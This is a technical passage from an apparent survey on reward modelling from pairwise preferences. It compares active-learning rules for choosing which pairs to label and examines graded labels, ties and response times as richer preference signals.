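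## Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can usually generate far more pairs than they can afford to label. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, so 500 prompts make 22,500. Active learning means using the current model to decide which examples people should label next. According to Stanford's course materials, well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of annotation cost. Experimental results are more mixed, partly because the common selection rules favour very different pairs.

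### The selection loop

The developer samples prompts, generates several responses to each, and lists candidate pairs. The current reward model scores every response. The difference between two scores is the pair's predicted margin, which gives a predicted probability p̂. A selection rule ranks the candidates, labellers judge the highest-ranked batch, and the developer retrains the reward model on all the labels so far. The next round uses the new model's predictions. In the first round there is no useful reward model, so the developer has to choose pairs at random or by their features alone.

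| Rule | What it maximises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to 50–50 (entropy) | −p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂) | Chooses near-copies |
| Largest predicted gap | Absolute value of the predicted margin | Chooses saturated pairs |
| Greatest feature diversity | det(Σ zzᵀ) over the batch | Ignores saturation |
| D-optimal design | det(Σ p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ) over the batch | Relies on one estimate of each margin |
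| Bayesian information gain | H(average prediction) − average H | Needs a realistic set of plausible models |

The largest-gap rule makes sense if a developer mainly wants to find excellent responses, because it checks the ones that the model already rates highest. A past-aware version of D-optimal design adds the information from earlier labels before taking the determinant.

Searching every possible batch for the highest determinant would take far too long. One shortcut is to add pairs one at a time. If V is the current covariance matrix of the weights, Stanford gives the increase in the log determinant from one more pair as

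log(1 + p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀVz).

zᵀVz is the variance of the pair's margin under the developer's current uncertainty. A pair therefore scores well if its outcome is unpredictable and its margin is poorly known. When the increase is small, half of it equals the earlier approximation to expected information gain.

### How the rules differ on a small pool

Suppose a developer currently estimates the weights as 0.8 for detail and 1.2 for caution, each with an independent standard error of 0.5, and both estimates are correct. The developer can choose two of these five pairs to label.

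| Pair | Feature difference (detail, caution) | Predicted margin | p̂(1 − p̂) | Expected information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: near-copies | (0.3, −0.2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| B: detailed answer against cautious answer | (3, −2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C: good answer against slightly worse one | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.105 | 0.04 |
| D: full answer against broken response | (4, 1) | 4.4 | 0.012 | 0.10 |
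| E: full, cautious answer against broken response | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Each of the five rules gives a different batch. The next table shows the standard errors the developer would get by collecting 100 labels on each chosen pair and using only those labels.

| Rule | Pairs chosen | Standard error of the caution weight (true value 1.2) | Standard error of the tradeoff (true value 1.5) |
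|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to 50–50 | A and B | infinite | 0.12 |
| Largest predicted gap | D and E | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Greatest feature diversity | B and E | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| D-optimal design | B and C | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Bayesian information gain, one pair at a time | B and D | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Labels on pair B alone are enough to estimate the tradeoff, so every rule that includes it does well on that measure. The entropy rule otherwise selects near-copies of B, which differ in the same direction and so leave the scale of the weights unknown. The largest-gap rule provides almost no useful information about the tradeoff. Even its standard error of 3.3 understates the uncertainty, because 100 labels on pair E would be unanimous about 97% of the time.

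D-optimal design and Bayesian information gain select different second pairs. D-optimal design takes pair D's estimated margin of 4.4 as exact, which makes the pair nearly saturated. The Bayesian rule accounts for the margin's standard deviation of 2.1. The margin could plausibly be 1 or 2, and a label would help rule that out. D-optimal design is better here because the current weights are right, but the developer wouldn't know that in advance.

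### Testing eight rules with simulated labellers

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, including the five above. Another was a coreset method, which looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the whole pool. The responses came from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The 40,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets.

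Existing reward models simulated the human labellers. In each round, the researchers sampled 500 training prompts, drew 20,000 candidate pairs from the responses to those prompts, and labelled a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs. They then retrained a small neural network that took the language model's internal summary of a prompt and response as its input. They tested how well the network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how high the simulated labeller scored the response the network ranked first. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

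D-optimal selection and its past-aware version performed best on both measures and varied less between runs than the other methods. Doubling the number of sampled prompts or the width of the network made little difference. The study reports its results as curves without numerical tables, so they are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for any specific number of labels saved. *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of the study, describes the ideal pairs as "not too obvious or too subtle".

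Smaller batches also helped D-optimal selection, while the other methods showed no clear trend. More frequent retraining is one likely reason, since the predicted margins stay up to date. The way the researchers approximated the best batch may be another. They gave every candidate a weight of 1, calculated how much the determinant would change if each weight changed slightly, and chose the pairs with the largest effect. This gives pair i a score proportional to

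p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ,

where M is the information matrix for the whole candidate pool. The score is lower for directions that are already common in the pool, but two identical pairs always get the same score. A large batch can therefore include both.

#### What simulated labellers leave untested

A reward model applies one fixed set of preferences and doesn't have the lapses of human labellers, who may tire, skim or miss a dangerous sentence halfway down a long answer. D-optimal selection favours pairs with large differences that cancel out, so it will overestimate how informative those pairs are if people pay less attention to them.

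The same kind of reward model also defined the correct answers in the tests. The experiment therefore shows that D-optimal selection can reproduce a consistent scoring function with fewer queries. It can't show how many labels the method would save if people did the labelling, or whether it would produce a language model that people prefer.

#### Comparing answers to different prompts

In a cross-prompt comparison, the labeller sees two prompts, each with its own response, and says which response better answers its prompt. Allowing these comparisons greatly enlarges the pool of pairs to choose from. Sun and colleagues argue that when a reward model is based on features, there is no inherent reason to compare only answers to the same prompt.

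When Shen and colleagues allowed cross-prompt pairs, all the methods generally became more efficient, and the entropy rule improved most. This may be because two equally good answers to the same prompt are often near-copies, whereas equally good answers to different prompts usually differ in many features. The same entropy formula would then choose evenly matched pairs that are more informative.

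This advantage may not hold for human labellers. A reward model can score each prompt-response combination separately, and those scores can then be compared. But a person may have no stable answer when asked whether one response is better as sleep advice than another is as tax advice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the idea depends on rewards having a common scale and changing smoothly from one prompt to another. The most plausible way to try it with people is on prompts that differ only slightly, such as two versions of the sleep question.

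### Tests with human votes

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, tested selection rules on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They used the rules to choose which comparisons language models would judge, and used separate human votes for evaluation. They combined 32 to 512 human labels with 256 to 1,024 model judgements, and repeated the test for 17 model judges and 15 splits of the data.

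They measured accuracy on those votes. They also measured a form of regret, which estimates how much a language model trained on the learned reward would differ from one trained on a reward fitted to human votes.

| Method | Regret, thousandths | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
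| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection had half the regret of random selection but predicted human votes no better. The entropy rule did worse than collecting no new labels. The reward had only two features, so the toss-ups this rule selects may have left the reward's scale poorly estimated. That could have increased regret, but it would not explain why the entropy rule also came last on accuracy, because accuracy does not depend on scale.

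The last method makes the same adjustment as the earlier example with an unknown quality gap. It subtracts the information that bias in the judge could explain equally well, then prioritizes the weights that most affect the trained language model.

#### Stopping once the winner is clear

If the goal is only to rank responses, a developer can stop labelling a pair once its winner is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, turn this into a simple rule. In each round, label the pair with the highest value of

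confidence width − |predicted margin|,

where the confidence width is how far the true margin could plausibly lie from the prediction. If the result is negative, the whole confidence interval is on one side of zero and the winner is already clear.

With a width of two standard errors, pair A in the earlier pool scores 0.36, B scores 3.6, and C, D and E score below zero. The rule ranks B far above the others and, unlike the entropy rule, doesn't rate the near-copies equally. But it would never select C, so it suits a developer who wants only the order of responses better than one who also needs the scale.

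Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than a method that reduces uncertainty equally for every pair. Suppose there are d pairs, each depending on a different weight, and all the margins are 1 except for one small margin ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the equal-uncertainty method needs about d/ε² labels, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest margin of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

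They also analyse a more elaborate algorithm. The main term in its label requirement is within a constant factor, 1/(8σ′(B)), of the minimum possible, where B is the largest margin. This factor is about 7 when B is 4 and 51 when B is 6, so saturation weakens this guarantee too. The algorithm must also collect a second set of labels on the pairs it chose, because its confidence bounds hold only if earlier answers don't influence the choice of pairs.

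Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on the human labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They trained a linear reward on top of a frozen Gemma 2 model, adding 50 labels at a time, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule gave the highest accuracy. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled, while choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted margins started slowly and caught up.

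They attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels, but their formula for D-optimal design uses weights fitted to those labels, so the explanation seems incomplete. They also used each reward model to pick the best of eight responses, with two other reward models as judges. Their rule again did best on average. Its lead was largest over a method that labels the first uncertain pair found and smaller over D-optimal design, and some confidence intervals included zero.

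A simulation showed how the entropy rule can lead to poor coverage. Of 100 pairs, 40 had small margins and differed from one another almost entirely along one direction. The entropy rule selected mostly these pairs for labelling, so the labels gave little information about the other directions.

### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters during online direct preference optimisation, where the language model keeps generating new responses as it trains. The active method first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the model's responses were most unpredictable, and then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap. Entropy here describes the text of the responses, so high entropy doesn't mean that labels were close to 50–50.

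Reward models and versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels and also judged the trained models. The table gives win rates, averaged over three runs, against the model before preference training.

| Task and judge | Model trained | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
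| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random selection won all six of these comparisons and 17 of the study's 27 overall. The active method sometimes prevented training from collapsing. When Gemma 2B was trained on harmlessness with a weak judge, random selection lowered its average score on standard benchmarks by 12 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for active selection. But training with the active method collapsed on other tasks, so this benefit isn't dependable.

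Active selection also took 20 times as long per round, at 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time matters if an automatic judge supplies the labels, but if people supply them, three minutes of computing matters little and the method's poor win rates are a much better reason to avoid it.

These results are strong evidence against one selection rule, which deliberately chooses pairs with wide predicted margins. Its poor performance is consistent with saturation, although its choice of prompts could also be responsible. Oh and colleagues did not test D-optimal design or any rule that favours close pairs, so their results don't conflict with those of Shen and colleagues. Their results do show that active selection doesn't guarantee better data.

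### Why good rules can still choose badly

Every rule that uses p̂ depends on predictions from an unfinished model. Suppose a model trained on a few hundred labels has the right tradeoffs but makes every margin three times too large. It then predicts a margin of 4.5 for a pair whose true margin is 1.5, and D-optimal design underestimates the pair's information by a factor of 14.

If the model wrongly predicts a close vote on a pair, the developer will usually collect labels, see a lopsided vote and update the model. But if it wrongly predicts a clear winner, the pair may never reach a labeller, so the error can persist for many rounds. Starting with a varied batch and always including some random pairs reduces this risk.

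If the pool contains 50 near-identical versions of pair B, a rule that scores each pair separately may choose all 50. Choosing pairs one at a time helps, because each choice reduces the value of similar pairs. With the same starting uncertainty as before, the first copy of pair B increases the log determinant by 0.59, the second by 0.37 and the third by 0.27.

Sometimes the pool leaves little room to improve on random selection. If every pair has a win probability between 30% and 70%, the least informative label provides at least 84% as much information about its pair's margin as the most informative one. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model's own responses already provide a rich pool, which may be why random selection did so well.

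Agreement rates give a rough limit on how much a developer can gain by choosing closer pairs. The rate among InstructGPT's training labellers implies that their comparisons carried, on average, 55% as much information as a toss-up. Replacing every pair with a toss-up whose feature differences were equally large would therefore multiply the information by at most 1.8. Better coverage could add to this gain, but closer margins alone could cut the number of labels needed by 80% only if the original pool were much more saturated.

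### A collection procedure for human labellers

A developer with a budget of 10,000 labels could start with the allocation below. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, and the exact shares are guesses.

| Use | Labels | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 200 random pairs, five labels each | 1,000 | Bradley–Terry arithmetic and practice in choice surveys |
| Moderately close pairs with large attribute differences | 6,500 | Theory and simulated labellers; mixed evidence from human votes |
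| Random pairs | 2,000 | Mostly inference |
| Obvious pairs | 500 | Common practice for attention checks; inference for gross failures |

The developer can use the pilot to judge whether selecting closer pairs is worthwhile. This involves calculating how often any two of a pair's five labellers disagree, averaging that rate over all pairs and dividing by two. If the result is 0.20, closer pairs could increase the average information by at most a quarter, and random selection may be good enough. If it is 0.05, they could increase it up to fivefold. The developer should also ask some labellers to repeat a few pairs several days later, to distinguish disagreement caused by differences in taste from disagreement caused by close margins.

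A reasonable target for the main batch is a predicted win probability between 20% and 80%. Labels at the edges of this band still provide 64% of the maximum information about the margin, and they help determine the scale. The theory supports a moderate band, but the exact limits are a matter of judgement. Within the band, the developer can add pairs one at a time using the D-optimal formula, or prompt the language model for responses with opposing strengths. Batches of a few hundred pairs allow frequent retraining.

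The features should also correspond to differences labellers can see. A large distance between a model's internal numbers might reflect only a change of topic or format. The developer can read a sample of the chosen pairs and discard near-copies. This check is an inference from the algebra, and none of the selection experiments tested it with people.

Random pairs provide a fair test of the reward model because they represent the pool that the selected pairs came from. Among random pairs where the model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, about 95% of labels should favour that response. If only 80% do, the model is overconfident and the developer is probably rejecting informative pairs. At InstructGPT's agreement rate, using a fifth of the labels on random pairs instead of toss-ups would reduce the information about margins by only about 9%.

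Obvious pairs are still useful for measuring lapses. If labellers answer 5% of pairs at random, 500 labels at a margin of 6 should contain about 14 wrong answers, enough to estimate the lapse rate with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Twenty such checks would be enough to identify a labeller who guesses half the time, since that person would get about five wrong, but too few to measure smaller differences in care reliably.

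The other use is to teach the reward model about gross failures. In one run by Oh and colleagues, Gemma 2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while a reward model designed for safety still gave it a win rate above 70%. An empty response is harmless, so that score may have been sensible for safety alone, but it would be disastrous as the only training signal. A developer can add pairs in which one response is empty, repetitive or off-topic, and label most of them without paying annotators, because the winner is already known. Variety matters more than quantity for these pairs, since hundreds of empty responses would not teach the reward model to reject a fluent answer to the wrong question.

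## Graded answers, ties and response times

Saturation depends on the question as well as the pair, so a developer who already has lopsided pairs can still learn from them by asking labellers a different question. When one of two answers about sleep breaks off halfway, almost all labellers will prefer the other, but they may disagree about whether it is better or much better.

### A boundary between "better" and "much better"

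In the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller in effect perceives the margin plus a logistic error and picks the first response if the result is above zero. An ordered-answer model adds more boundaries. Suppose a labeller calls the first response "much better" when the perceived margin is above 3 and "better" when it is between 0 and 3, and uses the same two grades in favour of the second response. Then

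P(first is much better) = σ(Δ − 3).

If labellers answer "much better" when the margin they perceive exceeds 3, the probability of that answer follows the Bradley–Terry curve moved three units to the right. At a true margin of 4, 73% of labellers answer "much better", 25% answer "better", and 2% prefer the other response. A binary label then provides Fisher information of σ′(4) = 0.018 about the margin. Recording whether the labeller answered "much better" provides σ′(1) = 0.197, eleven times as much, if the developer knows the threshold and all labellers share it.

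With any number of grades, where pₖ is the probability of grade k, the information in one answer is

I = (1 − Σₖ pₖ³) / 3.

The sum is the probability that three labellers all give the same grade, so the information is a third of the probability that they don't. With only two possible answers, the formula reduces to p(1 − p).

| Margin | Two answers | Four grades (boundaries at 0 and ±3) | Six grades (boundaries at 0, ±2 and ±4) |
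|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.296 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.296 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.198 | 0.273 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.018 |

Even infinitely fine grades could not carry more than 1/3, so grading adds little when a pair is closely matched. It adds a lot when the margin is wide, but the grades still saturate once the margin is well past the last grade boundary.

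Grades also lose less information to careless labelling than binary labels do. If labellers choose at random on 5% of pairs, a binary label at a margin of 4 loses 60% of its information, while the grade boundary at 3 loses about 15%.

### Boundaries that are unknown or personal

If the developer has only one pair, with a margin of 4, and must also estimate the boundary, the information about the margin drops from 0.198 to 0.019. The share of "much better" answers depends on the distance between the margin and the boundary, so a larger share could equally result from a wider margin or a lower boundary.

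Close pairs can be used to locate a grade boundary at a margin of ±3. Labellers perceive a margin beyond ±3 on about 9.5% of evenly matched pairs, and a thousand labels on such pairs are enough to estimate the boundary with a standard error of 0.1. This works only if labellers' errors have the same spread on close pairs as on pairs with wide margins.

Labellers also use scales differently. A labeller whose boundary is at 4 says "much better" about a margin of 5 as often as a labeller whose boundary is at 3 says it about a margin of 4. If half the labellers have a boundary at 2 and half at 4, and the developer knows this but not which labellers have which boundary, the information the boundary provides at a margin of 4 falls from 0.197 to 0.147. If different labellers judge different kinds of pairs, the developer may mistake their habits for differences in reward.

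Grades may also measure confidence instead of strength. If two responses are identical except for one typing error, everyone can be certain which is better, though the difference hardly matters. A labeller who grades confidence might say "much better" where one who grades strength would say "better". Khorasani and colleagues note that their audit of strength grades cannot distinguish a larger difference in reward from one that is only larger relative to the noise.

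### How grades enter the loss

Meta experimented with a fixed margin when training the Llama 2 reward models. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, write it, the loss is

−log σ(Δ̂ − m),

where Δ̂ is the predicted margin in favour of the preferred response, and m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At a predicted margin of 4, the highest grade gives a gradient of 0.27 instead of 0.018, so an obvious pair continues to affect training for longer.

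For the highest grade, this loss is identical to that of an ordered model with a boundary at m, but the two methods differ on the other grades. In the four-grade model, an answer of "better" means that the perceived margin was below 3. Training on this answer raises a predicted margin below 1.5 and lowers one above 1.5. With a fixed margin, training on "better" always raises the predicted margin.

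This distorts the rewards. Suppose labellers follow the four-grade model, and the developer uses m = 3 for "much better" and m = 0 for "better". With enough labels, a pair with a true margin of 4 gets a learned margin of about 6.7, while a pair with a true margin of 0.4 gets about 0.5.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe two other common methods. One multiplies the ordinary loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade, so a strong label counts three times. The other replaces each grade with a probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest. This lowers predictions that are too high, but a pair that everyone gives the top grade ends up at a margin of 2.9, whether its true margin is 4 or 8.

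Their own method learns the boundaries from the data together with the rewards. One version maximises the probability of the observed grades. The other, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for every boundary that the predicted margin is on the wrong side of, so larger mistakes get larger penalties. Both need regularisation, because once the model fits every grade correctly, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by ten improves the fit further. The scale can therefore grow without limit, as it does with separable binary labels.

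Afsharrad and colleagues report results equal to or better than the older methods on several benchmarks. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the true one about 85% of the time. That is a lenient measure, but a model trained only on which response won doesn't predict grades at all.

#### Grades as shares of the vote

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, avoid boundaries. They give each grade a number between 0 and 1 and assume that the average grade equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If 80% prefer it and the available grades are 0, 0.5 and 1, labellers could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise answer 0.5. The variance of the answer is then 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a binary label. They also prove that, under this assumption, a model never fits random noise more easily with graded labels than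 with binary ones.

They suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This could make labellers' scales more consistent, but a scale based on vote shares also saturates. At a margin of 4, where 98.2% of people agree, their three-level scheme carries twice as much information as a binary label. A five-level scheme with grades at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1 carries about five times as much. Both ratios stay roughly the same at wider margins, so the information still shrinks exponentially.

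To test the idea, they generated labels with a 27-billion-parameter reward model and trained two smaller reward models on those labels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a third level. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the gap between binary labels and exact probabilities was at most about half a percentage point. The simulated labels satisfied the unbiasedness assumption by construction, but people's grades may not.

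### Ties

A tie is a grade in the middle of the scale. In the Rao–Kupper model (1967), a labeller reports a tie when the perceived margin lies between −α and α. The first response wins with probability σ(Δ − α), which *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes as a shifted Bradley–Terry curve.

Allowing ties makes labels on wide pairs somewhat more informative. If α is 1, a label at a margin of 4 gives 0.045 units of information instead of 0.018, because a labeller who sees little difference can report a tie instead of choosing the worse response. At a margin of exactly zero, a tie gives no local information about the margin, because a slight change in the margin leaves the probability of a tie unchanged.

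Developers often discard ties, and whether this distorts the rewards depends on why people report ties. Under the Rao–Kupper model with α = 1, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining labels raises a margin of 0.4 to 0.58 and a margin of 4 to 5.0. The Davidson model of 1970 instead assumes that the odds between a win and a loss depend only on the two responses' strengths, so discarding ties loses data but leaves the margins correct.

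Liu, Pan and colleagues trained models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 92.2% to 93.4% for Llama and from 93.6% to 94.7% for Gemma. The effect on RewardBench was inconsistent. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, because a model can fit those labels perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

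Ties had a much larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Without them, the average loss measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. Predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of 0.69. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. The models trained without ties probably gave extreme margins to pairs they ranked wrongly, and the ties seem to have reduced those margins.

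*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from modelling ties, and *TODO* (2024) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO) with ties consistently outperforms ordinary DPO. Liu, Pan and colleagues object that a tie model adds a parameter to tune and that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. The objection about tuning is weaker when the developer learns the boundary from the data, as Afsharrad and colleagues do.

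### Ranking comparisons by strength

ResponseRank, proposed by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses only the order of the strength signals. It divides comparisons into groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one labeller. Within each group, it ranks comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to reproduce this ranking, using the predicted margins as scores. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

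Ranking pairs by margin can separate two obvious pairs that binary labels hardly distinguish. If their margins are 4 and 6, the second pair ranks above the first with probability σ(6 − 4) = 88% under ResponseRank's model. The ranking is informative because that outcome is far from certain. Ranking a very close pair against a very wide one would saturate again.

In simulations where each group of comparisons had its own response speed, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy. A method that predicted margins directly from response times did worse than one that ignored the times, because it didn't account for the differences in speed between groups.

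Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on MultiPref, using 30 splits of the data. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was the most useful signal, raising accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and response time did poorly.

When it used agreement as the signal, the method needed about 30% fewer pairs to match ordinary training. But measuring agreement takes several labels per pair, so this reduces labelling only for a developer who would have collected those labels anyway. Agreement among four people also saturates as the margin grows. All four agree 15% of the time at a margin of 0.4, 93% at a margin of 4 and 99% at a margin of 6. Agreement can therefore separate close pairs from obvious ones, but it helps little in ranking the obvious ones.

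### Margins adjusted for uncertainty

Khorasani and colleagues combine strength grades with an estimate of how noisy each prompt is. They work with DPO, where a response's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. Let G be the difference in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, m a margin proportional to the grade, and q a learned scale for the prompt. Their two versions put one of these scores into the sigmoid:

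- Advantage-only: G/q − m
- Whole-residual: (G − m)/q

If m and q are both 2, the advantage-only score becomes positive once G exceeds 4. The whole-residual score becomes positive once G exceeds 2, but it changes half as fast around that point as it would with q = 1. With q = 1 for every prompt, both scores are the same as DPO with a fixed margin for each grade.

They first train five auxiliary models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each one to score the prompts it wasn't trained on. A small network then learns to predict q, which is kept between 0.5 and 2, from the prompt. The network pools evidence across prompts because 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts have only one pair of responses, which makes a separate estimate for each of those prompts impossible. However, q may reflect errors in the auxiliary models as well as disagreement among people.

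The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on 800 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge. SimPO is an existing method that also adjusts for response length.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin for each grade | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Whole-residual, adjusted for length | 61.5% | 65.3% |

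Without the length adjustment, learning q gave the larger model little or no advantage over a fixed margin. With the adjustment, setting q to 1 reduced that model's win rate from 65.3% to 56.6%, so combining the two seems to matter. These results come from one training seed, and Khorasani and colleagues did not retune every baseline. The results measure the quality of the trained model's responses according to the judge, not whether training recovered the true margins or tradeoffs.

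Like Meta's fixed margin, an intermediate grade sets a target that the model should exceed, with no upper limit. Khorasani and colleagues distinguish these margins from the boundaries of an ordered-answer model.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Drift-diffusion models, which are standard in psychology, can explain this. In these models, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two limits, and the evidence moves faster towards the correct limit when the difference in reward is larger.

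Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which the choices alone follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If a toss-up takes one unit of time on average, a pair with margin Δ takes

tanh(Δ/2) / (Δ/2).

The information in the choice and the decision time together is a quarter of this average.

| Margin | Vote for the better response | Average decision time | Information: choice alone | Information: choice and time |
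|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.105 | 0.190 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.018 | 0.121 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |

As the margin rises from 4 to 6, the vote barely changes, but the average decision time falls by almost a third. Consistent with this, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of their estimator, which uses decision times as well as choices, grows only polynomially with the size of the rewards, while the error from using choices alone grows exponentially.

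The method relies on the identity that the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, divided by the average decision time is proportional to the difference in reward. With one label per pair, the developer has to estimate the average time from similar pairs, and errors in that estimate would normally carry over to the reward. The method's loss cancels the main effect of these errors. The method did better than choice-only training on synthetic and semi-synthetic tests, including one with images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same type of model to adapt a reward model to new people, and proves that this is not generally possible from binary labels alone.

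Response times could also help when labellers have different tastes, which is the problem *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) addresses. If two equal groups have opposite margins of 4, the votes split evenly, as they would if every labeller were indifferent, but the average decision should take about half as long.

The best direct evidence on response times comes from the rotated-bar experiment in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The average response took 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, while the choice carried almost none. The drop in time roughly fits the drift-diffusion formula if seeing the bars and pressing a key took about 0.4 seconds of each response.

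#### Why long texts are harder

Reading two answers takes much longer than looking at two bars. Suppose a labeller spends 150 seconds reading the answers and would need 10 more seconds to decide if they were equally good. The formula then predicts decision times of 4.8 seconds at a margin of 4 and 3.3 seconds at a margin of 6. A 10% change in reading time would shift the total by 15 seconds, ten times the difference between those two decision times. A broken response is also quick to read because it is short, so a fast choice may reflect the response's length instead of a strong preference.

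Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time spent before deciding may depend on the text. In the MultiPref experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by annotator and by length, and response times still didn't help. They suspect the cause was the annotation form, which also asked for grades, categories and justifications. A fairer test would record when the labeller finishes reading and ask only for a choice, though people often start deciding while they read.

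### A richer label or a better pair

In the sleep example, a developer could estimate the tradeoff by comparing two good answers with the broken one. The first scores 4 on detail and 1 on caution, and the second scores 1 on detail and 4 on caution. Their margins over the broken answer are 4.4 and 5.6. The developer could instead use one balanced pair with a feature difference of (3, −2). The table gives approximate standard errors from 100 labels in total, when the true tradeoff is 1.5.

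| Pairs | Answer recorded | Standard error of the tradeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two wide pairs | Choice only | 1.3 |
| Two wide pairs | Four grades, known boundaries | 0.33 |
| Two wide pairs | Choice and exact decision time | 0.33 |
| Balanced pair | Choice only | 0.125 |
| Balanced pair | Four grades, known boundaries | 0.12 |

Grades or decision times make the estimate from the wide pairs about four times as precise, a gain that would otherwise take 16 times as many labels. Plain choices on the balanced pair still give a more precise estimate. The developer would need about 700 graded labels on the wide pairs to match it.

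The estimate from the balanced pair also depends less on how people use the scale. If the labellers who judged the second wide pair set their boundary half a unit higher than the others, and the developer didn't know, the estimated tradeoff would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3, and collecting more labels would not correct the error. A 50–50 vote on the balanced pair gives the tradeoff without relying on any boundary.

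Collecting grades is still sensible because it takes so little extra time. On a toss-up, an answer on a four-grade scale carries 9% more information than a simple choice. If a labeller takes three minutes to read and judge a pair, a grade is worth asking for if it adds less than about 16 seconds. Recording response times takes even less effort, but the evidence that they help with long answers is weak.

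Grades are most useful for existing datasets, where changing the pairs would mean paying for new labels. Developers don't always use all the grades they collect. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3, then treated the top two as equivalent and discarded pairs with the other two. This removed many of the close pairs and the distinction that would have been most informative about wide pairs.
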